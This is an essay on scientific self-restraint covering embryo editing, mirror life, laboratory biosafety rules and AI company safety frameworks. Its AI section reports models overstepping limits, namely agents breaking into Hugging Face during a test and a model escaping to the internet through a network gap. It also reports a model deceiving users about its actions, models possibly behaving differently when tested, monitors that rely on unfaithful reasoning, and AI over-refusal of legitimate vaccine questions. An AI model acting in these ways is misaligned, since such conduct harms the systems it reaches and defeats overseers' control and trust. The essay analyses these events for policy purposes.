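Scientists disagreed about whether a stricter promise would have helped. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They proposed that a country could then permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. Other leading scientists thought it more useful to write detailed standards for the first acceptable cases.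 I think the moratorium's supporters had the better argument, because an impatient scientist could take detailed standards as a sign that permission was close.

Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. Their members have a commercial reason to keep ordinary gene therapy separate from edited babies, but that doesn't make them wrong. That year, American startups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said publicly that they were working towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding and said it would begin with laboratory research.

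Since late 2015, Congress has used the annual budget to stop the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials of embryo editing. A company could look for a more permissive country, but it would still have to explain why parents need editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

### Why mirror life alarmed the people who wanted to build it

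Many biological molecules have a handedness, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse them all at once, but a laboratory might eventually assemble one.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. Their argument has several steps:

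- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
- Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. They might do this in many species, because they wouldn't need to be adapted to any particular one.
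- Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Some mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, so they wouldn't necessarily starve.
- Built-in safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and someone with the organism in hand could engineer them away.
- Mirror antibiotics might protect some people and resistant crops some fields, but nobody could treat every ecosystem.

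The benefits look small in comparison, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell. The argument therefore includes all four premises of the case for a ban. The weakest premise is that the outcome would be catastrophic, because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case.

Several of these scientists had wanted to build a mirror bacterium. At a US National Science Foundation workshop in 2019, synthetic biologists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project to fund, Ornes reports. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The chemists making mirror molecules and the biologists trying to build cells from scratch also knew little about each other's progress, so each group thought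 the other was further from success than it was.

The doubts came from outside that circle. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the hypothesis. Kate Adamala, who had shared a federal grant to explore mirror life, was among those who changed their minds.

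Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he considered an earlier step in the immune response, which was central to the argument. Immune cells must first detect an invader with receptors that are themselves handed, and if they fail to detect it, the body may never start making antibodies.

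The same funder paid for Esvelt's early work and helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that now organises much of the discussion. That is a reason to want independent checks. But Adamala and Glass were arguing against their own research, so their testimony is more persuasive than a rival's would be.

### Molecules, ribosomes or cells

Nearly everyone in the debate wants research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because drugs made from them could last longer in the body. Adamala and colleagues would forbid research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium. They would also bar anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring sales of mirror DNA components. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, also distinguishes mirror components from anything that can replicate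 itself.

Scientists disagree about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs more cheaply than chemists can. It would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, wants the research to continue and thinks a ribosome is still far from a living organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line.

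Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit on research shouldn't be set just short of disaster, because then even a small breach would be dangerous (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). I find this convincing as a general rule, but it doesn't settle how much medical benefit to give up for a wider safety margin. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in the same article, would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept them if nobody ever put one in a cell. That compromise gives the benefit without creating a mirror organism, but it relies on everyone who has the ribosome keeping it out of cells.

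Institutions have mostly agreed on the easier part, which is not to create mirror life unless it is shown to be safe. Two of the 2024 authors wrote in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty after the 2025 Asilomar meeting against creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would be safe. The two knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and at the US National Academies, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it wouldn't fund research leading to one, Ornes reports. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised putting international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

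### The doubters

Some scientists question the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Other critics note that some sugars on microbes already come in both forms and that the immune system recognises both.

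These points make it less likely that every person would be defenceless. The animal studies conflict with the more pessimistic experiments, and the results may depend on which molecule researchers test and how they give it. Perrin's point about antibiotics is narrower, because antibiotics would help hospital patients but not the wild plants and insects that the ecological argument is about.

Others accept that there may be a danger but think the alarm is premature. Zhu says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that this threat to humanity was "about position 382 on my list", though he wants the discussion to continue. If they are right, a ban on building mirror cells would block almost no research today, because nobody can build one. Their objection matters much more for ribosomes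 and other research that people can already do.

At Asilomar, scientists could plan to start cautiously and learn from small experiments. That won't work for a mirror bacterium, because creating one to find out whether it is dangerous might itself be catastrophic. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude that action has to come before the first organism exists. But scientists can safely test how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, and which antibiotics should still work. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, offers grants for this research. Sufficiently reassuring results would be a reason to loosen the rules.

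### When self-restraint works

Four cases can't prove much, especially when they differ in several ways, but they suggest that the number of groups able to do the research matters, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, while many could edit embryos by 2018.

Law can make up for some of this. Suppose 100 laboratories could do a forbidden experiment, and each has an independent 1% chance of going ahead in a given year. If the threat of prison cut that chance to 0.1%, the risk that at least one goes ahead would fall from 63% to about 10%. Funding conditions also deter scientists who depend on grants, but they have much less effect on a startup with its own investors.

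Profit makes restraint harder. In 1975 nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, although Stanford had already applied for a patent on the technique. Fertility clinics now have paying customers. Mirror bacteria have none, which makes restraint easier, but Glass told Noema, for *The Doomsday Organism*, that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. A working mirror ribosome would bring that closer, because it would create an industry with reasons to want the next step toward mirror life.

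A clear boundary helps, but He Jiankui crossed one of the clearest. The main use of a clear boundary may be to make a breach obvious and punishment possible. The 14-day limit on embryo research was clear and, at least in Britain, backed by criminal law. It also happened to forbid something that hardly anyone could do for 30 years.

Mirror life has most of these advantages for now. No one is known to be trying to build it, and nobody would make money from it soon. But few laws restrict it, and the US restriction covers only federal funding. Kalra and colleagues warn that some scientists may still pursue it because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk, and that a government might mistake it for a usable weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China first and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Such a promise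 would be hard to defend for most weapons, but it makes sense here because a second mirror bacterium would do nothing to protect a country from the first.

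## Have laboratory rules made research safer, and what have they cost?

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so nobody can measure how well a promise not to build one works. There is also little good evidence on how many accidents ordinary laboratory rules prevent, although thousands of people have worked under them for decades. The evidence on how much these rules burden research is somewhat better.

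### Infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past its containment. The counts come from a search of journals, incident databases and online reports.

Half of the 309 infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One American outbreak, mostly among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones, accounted for 109 of these. Only three infections involved pathogens in the most dangerous of the four risk groups. About 69% of the infections came from procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment.

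In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped. The leak infected 10,528 people, 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review. The factory was making a routine vaccine, so a rule against dangerous experiments wouldn't have prevented the leak.

In several of the worst accidents, people didn't know what they were handling. A graduate student in Singapore caught SARS in August 2003 while working with samples that should have contained only West Nile virus. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, they also contained SARS virus, and investigators found poor records, missing or defective equipment and too little training. The student had contact with 84 people, none of whom fell ill. Blacksell and colleagues count 747 people exposed and 11 cases after SARS escaped from a laboratory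 in Beijing in 2004.

The accidents at US government laboratories in 2014 had similar causes. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax, smallpox or bird flu as a result. Staff found the forgotten smallpox vials during a move, not an inspection. CDC staff knew for about six weeks that a flu culture contained H5N1 before they told the agency's leaders.

CDC's director, Tom Frieden, responded to the 2014 accidents by setting up internal and external advisory groups on laboratory safety (Muoio, 2016, *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*). Labs reported no accidental transmissions the next year, but that doesn't show that the groups worked, since the 2014 accidents hadn't infected anyone either. In 2015 the Defense Department also discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah, which CDC's reforms didn't cover, had been shipping live anthrax, much the same mistake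 that CDC had made a year earlier.

### Why accident counts cannot measure a rule's effect

Blacksell and colleagues think laboratory infections have probably become rarer since the mid-20th century, but they warn that their own count could be "the tip of the iceberg". A 1951 American survey asked roughly 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections, while Blacksell and colleagues found 309 worldwide by reading what people had chosen to publish. The smaller number could reflect safer laboratories or only the difference in counting methods.

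The more recent reviews also disagree. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a 2025 review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, 276 of them in research laboratories. The three extra years probably don't explain why the total more than doubled. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that all existing lists are incomplete, partly because they rely on case studies that depend on people reporting their own accidents.

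The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted, and China for 11. American laboratories are unlikely to be 20 times as dangerous as Chinese ones, so Americans probably publish more of their accidents.

American law requires laboratories to report any release of a listed agent, meaning an exposure at work or an escape from primary containment. These reports give a more complete record than a literature search does, but they have become much more frequent.

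| Period | Reports of releases per year | Known infections |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | About 91 | 11 in seven years |
| 2019 | 219 | None |
| 2024 | 273 | None |

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* provides the earliest figures, and the 2019 figures come from an official report quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*. Readers would conclude that laboratories had become three times as dangerous if they looked only at the reports, but that the rules had been very successful if they looked only at the infections.

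The number of reported accidents depends on how many accidents happen and what share of them people report, and a stricter rule can change both. Suppose laboratories have 100 accidents a year and report 20% of them. If a new rule cuts accidents to 60 and raises the reporting rate to 60%, reports rise from 20 to 36 even though accidents fall by 40%. If a harsh rule instead made people hide their accidents, reports could fall while accidents increased.

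Infections are harder to hide than spills, but they are too rare to be much use for judging whether a rule works, and escapes that start epidemics are even rarer. Laboratories reported 11 infections in 2004–2010. Even if a new rule halved that rate, there would be only about a 50% chance that the fall over the next seven years would be too large to explain by luck.

In the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 report, 83 of the 273 reports came from registered laboratories, which had to pass an inspection before they could work with listed agents. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, typically clinical ones that had found a listed agent in a patient's sample. The programme judged that 42 releases carried little or no risk of exposure, and, judging from the totals, registered laboratories probably reported all 42. So the most closely supervised laboratories also seem to report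 more of the minor events.

Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release in 2024, 876 were at unregistered laboratories. That is an average of 4.6 people per unregistered laboratory and 1.7 per registered one. The difference is consistent with the rules protecting staff but doesn't prove that they do, because clinical staff often open a sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knows what it contains. Staff at registered laboratories might have similar accidents if they handled the same samples without knowing what was in them.

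The programme also reports that since 2003, work with listed agents in regulated laboratories has killed no workers and made nobody outside the laboratories ill. That record is good, but it covers only regulated work. Blacksell and colleagues count two American laboratory deaths from plague, even though the plague bacterium is a listed agent. In at least one case, in Chicago in 2009, the scientist had been working with a weakened strain that the rules exempt. He also had an undiagnosed illness that made him unusually vulnerable.

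The evidence for laboratory rules is strongest for simple precautions that remove a known cause of harm. In an early study of 50 typhoid infections among laboratory workers, investigators knew the route in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the worker had sucked a sample into a pipette by mouth. Stopping this practice clearly prevents infections, even without a statistical study to show it. The benefit of a background check or an annual form is much harder to show.

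### Local biosafety committees

Committees inside universities, companies and hospitals do much of the daily supervision. NIH's genetic-engineering guidelines require every institution that receives NIH money for such research to have such a committee. Each committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Members can't review projects in which they have a direct interest.

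A scientist tells the committee what organism she will use, how she will alter it and how she will contain it. She must wait for approval before starting riskier experiments, but she can start many routine ones as soon as she notifies the committee, and others are exempt. The committee can ask for a higher biosafety level, better training or a different organism. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

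The guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material rather than to all dangerous research. A laboratory that grows a natural pathogen without altering it may not need the committee's approval, though many universities require it anyway. This scope made more sense in 1976, when gene splicing was the new concern.

Evidence on how well the committees work is old and comes mostly from critics. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. Some had hardly met, so they can't have reviewed much research. Others refused to release minutes or blacked out much of the text, though poor records don't prove that their reviews were careless.

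The group's records requests also revealed that Texas A&M University had not told CDC about a worker who caught brucellosis in the laboratory in 2006, although the law required it to. CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The case supports openness, because outsiders found something that the committee and the federal inspectors had missed.

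Outsiders used to have to ask for the minutes of biosafety committee meetings. NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of meetings held since 1 June 2025 online, and it publishes the committees' membership lists. In 2025 NIH also began an initiative to modernise its biosafety rules and held meetings around the country to collect advice, including on whether oversight should depend on an experiment's risk instead of the technique it uses.

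Published minutes will let researchers compare committees on a large scale for the first time. They could count how often each committee meets, how many projects it changes and how long approval takes. But a committee that expects hostile readers may write less down, so the length of its minutes alone won't show whether its reviews have improved. The July 2026 policy has also given universities the harder task of doing the first analysis of an experiment's potential for societal harm. People who are good at choosing a safety cabinet may have little experience with this kind of analysis.

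### The cost of the listed-agent rules

The select agent laws that Congress passed after the anthrax attacks built on a 1996 law that controlled transfers, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

These rules take up a lot of scientists' time. The FBI checks everyone who wants access to select agents, and approval lasts three years. The Federal Select Agent Program must approve each transfer between laboratories and many changes to the research itself. In 2024 it approved 960 amendments to registrations, 551 of which changed the aims or details of existing work. It also approved one laboratory's registration five years after receiving the application. The programme's report doesn't explain the delay, which could have been the applicant's fault.

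*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that the Defense Department and other agencies have their own stricter rules for listed agents on top of these requirements. This makes it hard to measure what any one rule costs.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) published the best-known attempt to measure the new laws' overall effect on research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers, authors and collaborations in published anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws. Contrary to what many scientists feared, the number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

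However, the research cost per paper rose about two- to five-fold. Authors also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen among researchers who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

The two- to five-fold figure almost certainly overstates the effect of the rules, because the government sharply increased biodefence spending at the same time, and a funding boom can itself lower output per dollar. Suppose a field's budget rises from $10 million to $50 million a year, but its output only doubles from 100 papers to 200 because some of the money goes to buildings and less promising projects. The cost per paper has risen 2.5 times without any new rule. Vaccine development is also expensive and produces few papers. *Klebsiella* is a reasonable comparison for the turnover of authors, but its researchers had no similar boom, so the comparison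 can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money.

The turnover figure is therefore more convincing than the cost figure. But a boom attracts researchers who stay only briefly as well as specialists, so some turnover would be expected even without the rules.

### The stem-cell limits

A better study examines a rule made for moral reasons rather than laboratory safety. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, because he objected to destroying embryos to derive new ones. Scientists could still use new lines with non-federal funding.

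*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examines how much American research would have taken place without the limits. It separately counts the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. It does the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was equally new and exciting but faced no such limits.

This comparison removes trends that affected American science in general. For example, if American output fell to 90% of foreign output in RNA interference but to 45% in stem cells, the study would estimate that the policy had halved American stem-cell research.

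American stem-cell output was an estimated 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and Americans with foreign collaborators lost less than those without. Furman and colleagues infer from interviews that the elite universities found other funding and that some scientists kept working through partners in less restrictive countries.

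The study has two weak points. First, American output had already fallen by 51% in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the election of late 2000, which can explain only some of it. Second, the result depends on the comparison field. When they compared against adult and animal stem cell research instead of RNA interference, a clear American decline remained only in 2002 and 2003. They argue that this comparison is misleading because scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells may have moved into those fields. That is plausible, and it would mean that some of the research shifted to other stem cells instead of stopping.

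*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limits increased stem-cell funding worldwide by prompting American states, companies and charities to pay. This could be consistent with the findings of Furman and colleagues, who measured America's position relative to other countries, not the world total. But they found that little of the states' money had arrived when the American recovery began.

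The results suggest that a funding rule can sharply slow research for two or three years without stopping it, if scientists want to do the work and someone else will pay. Research on dangerous pathogens has fewer rich private backers than stem cell research does, so the US ban of 2026 may stop more work for longer. The listed-agent law gives scientists even fewer ways to continue, because it applies no matter who pays.

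### Four ways a rule can make research less safe

A rule that slows research may still be worth having. It defeats its own purpose if it delays vaccines and treatments, drives out skilled people, discourages accident reporting, or moves the work to places with weaker oversight.

The most serious concern is that the rules slow work on vaccines and treatments, but this effect is also the least well measured. After the government tightened the listed-agent rules, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that they might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable, according to *Pathogen Security*. The fall in papers per dollar fits their warning, but paper counts don't measure progress on vaccines, and the same laws also funded a great deal of vaccine research. The 2014 funding pause delayed some flu projects by years, and an AI system that refuses a vaccine developer's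 legitimate question could also waste time. No one has a good estimate of how many countermeasures these restrictions have delayed. Researchers could try to estimate this by comparing how long vaccines for listed and unlisted pathogens with similar funding took to reach trials.

There is some evidence that skilled people leave. Turnover among authors is higher, and the number of people approved to handle listed agents fell 16%, from 10,639 in 2010 to 8,902 in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. But changes to the list can also reduce these numbers, and the three institutions that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Having fewer people handling the agents and fewer freezers storing them could also make a leak less likely. Safety could suffer, though, if the most experienced people leave and novices replace them, and the official figures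 don't include anyone's experience.

The evidence is mixed on whether the rules discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. Texas A&M kept an infection from CDC despite a legal duty to report it, and CDC's own staff were slow to report the contaminated flu culture. Fear of punishment may have contributed in both cases, though embarrassment alone would be enough to explain them. But reports of releases have tripled under the listed-agent rules, and one reason may be that reporting carries little risk of punishment. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, suspended no registrations and referred one institution to investigators, over its inventory and records.

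This is a reason to worry about the harsher penalties in the July 2026 policy. Nobody yet knows whether they will make scientists more careful, less candid or both.

The stem-cell study shows that scientists use foreign partners when money at home comes with limits. It doesn't show that they chose less careful laboratories, and stem cells can't start an epidemic. For pathogens, Dias and colleagues found that papers co-written by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. If the rules had simply pushed dangerous work overseas, both should have increased.

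*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts think the risk of an escape is low where regulation is well developed and strongly enforced. If they are right, work that moves to badly run laboratories becomes more dangerous. The United States inspected its own registered laboratories 196 times in 2024, but it has no comparable information about the laboratories where the work might go.

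## Who limits AI research today?

Federal inspectors visit America's registered pathogen laboratories, but no law requires anyone to inspect an AI company before it trains a frontier model. The company usually decides by itself whether to start, pause or stop training. Governments have begun to regulate these models, but mostly after a company releases or uses them.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, and released the model in stages until that November. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, later accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2's release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

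### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's written account of what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It usually starts with a capability threshold, which describes something harmful that a model might be able to do. The company runs evaluations to find out whether the model can do it. If it can, the company must put a safeguard in place before going further, and a named person or board decides whether the safeguard is good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that these policies set conditions for halting both development and release, and that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before release and afterwards.

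A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests from all but trusted users, pay outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and protect the model's parameters from theft. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether these measures are adequate, and they don't need the agreement of anyone outside the company.

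The evaluations are probably the weakest part, because a model can fail a test it would have passed if the testers had used the model better. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Both statements are in the public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

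### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund called version 3 the policy's most significant update yet.

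Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't promise to take the industry-wide steps alone, because one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful rivals carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

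The strength of this argument depends on how the rivals react. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 3.9%. If one pauses and the others carry on, the total falls to about 3.0%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises each rival's risk by more than a third. But if the company that pauses was the careful one, with a risk of only 0.2%, a rise in each rival's risk from 1% to about 1.07% would cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest for the safest company, and every company has a motive to believe that it is the safest.

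Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its safeguards match theirs.

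Neither promise is likely to bind Anthropic often. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company also rarely has strong evidence about what its rivals do in private. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but that doesn't require it to pause.

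The new version did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks them to. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

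Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also accepted that the old policy had made it easy to believe Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

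Anthropic had already dropped an earlier promise. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. NIH also loosened its genetic-engineering rules as evidence came in, but the laboratories that had to follow those rules couldn't rewrite them, as Anthropic can with its own policy.

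### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that could open up new ones. Models that reach the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development. On paper, this restricts research more directly than Anthropic's framework. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

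| | Anthropic, version of July 2026 | OpenAI, version of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| When it must hold back development | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't | When a model reaches Critical and the safeguards are inadequate |
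| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group |
| Who watches the deciders | Board, trust, staff and some outside reviewers | A committee of the board |

The description of who decides at OpenAI comes from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies.

The distinction between High and Critical in OpenAI's framework proved inadequate in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The harm happened during development, but the framework's special requirement for safeguards at that stage didn't apply because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs to go beyond the framework.

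### The training pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. At this stage, models often run code and use other software, so a model that misbehaves can do damage.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let the work resume one piece at a time. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and slowed Astra's development. OpenAI's framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but a White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

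In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August after putting new security and safety requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Judging by these announcements, OpenAI set the requirements and decided for itself that it had met them.

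Under the new requirements, OpenAI isolated risky work more strongly from the internet, and automated monitors began to watch all RL training and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The monitors partly rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the real causes of its behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise this problem.

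OpenAI also had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests and decided what followed from them. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had designed its August controls so that a single breach wouldn't give a model internet access. Either the design was flawed or OpenAI hadn't fully implemented it. OpenAI had not needed an outsider's approval before resuming work.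 It later described further changes, including a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds and a rule that frontier models should be trained without live internet access.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September in a separate decision about release. Its researchers had found in internal tests that the model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on these findings and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision is a poor test of self-restraint because a company has commercial reasons not to sell a product that deceives its customers. OpenAI also hoped to train later models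 from the same base, so it did not give up the research behind the model.

After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic first said that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks.

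In November Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. The company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and said that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones.

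If rivals are only three months behind, a six-week halt uses up almost half of a company's lead. But all of these halts were short compared with the US government's pause on flu research, which lasted more than three years. They show that AI companies will accept a delay of some weeks, but no company has yet had to choose between keeping its safeguards and falling permanently behind. The companies also chose their own restart dates, as the flu researchers did in 2012.

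### Safety cases before training

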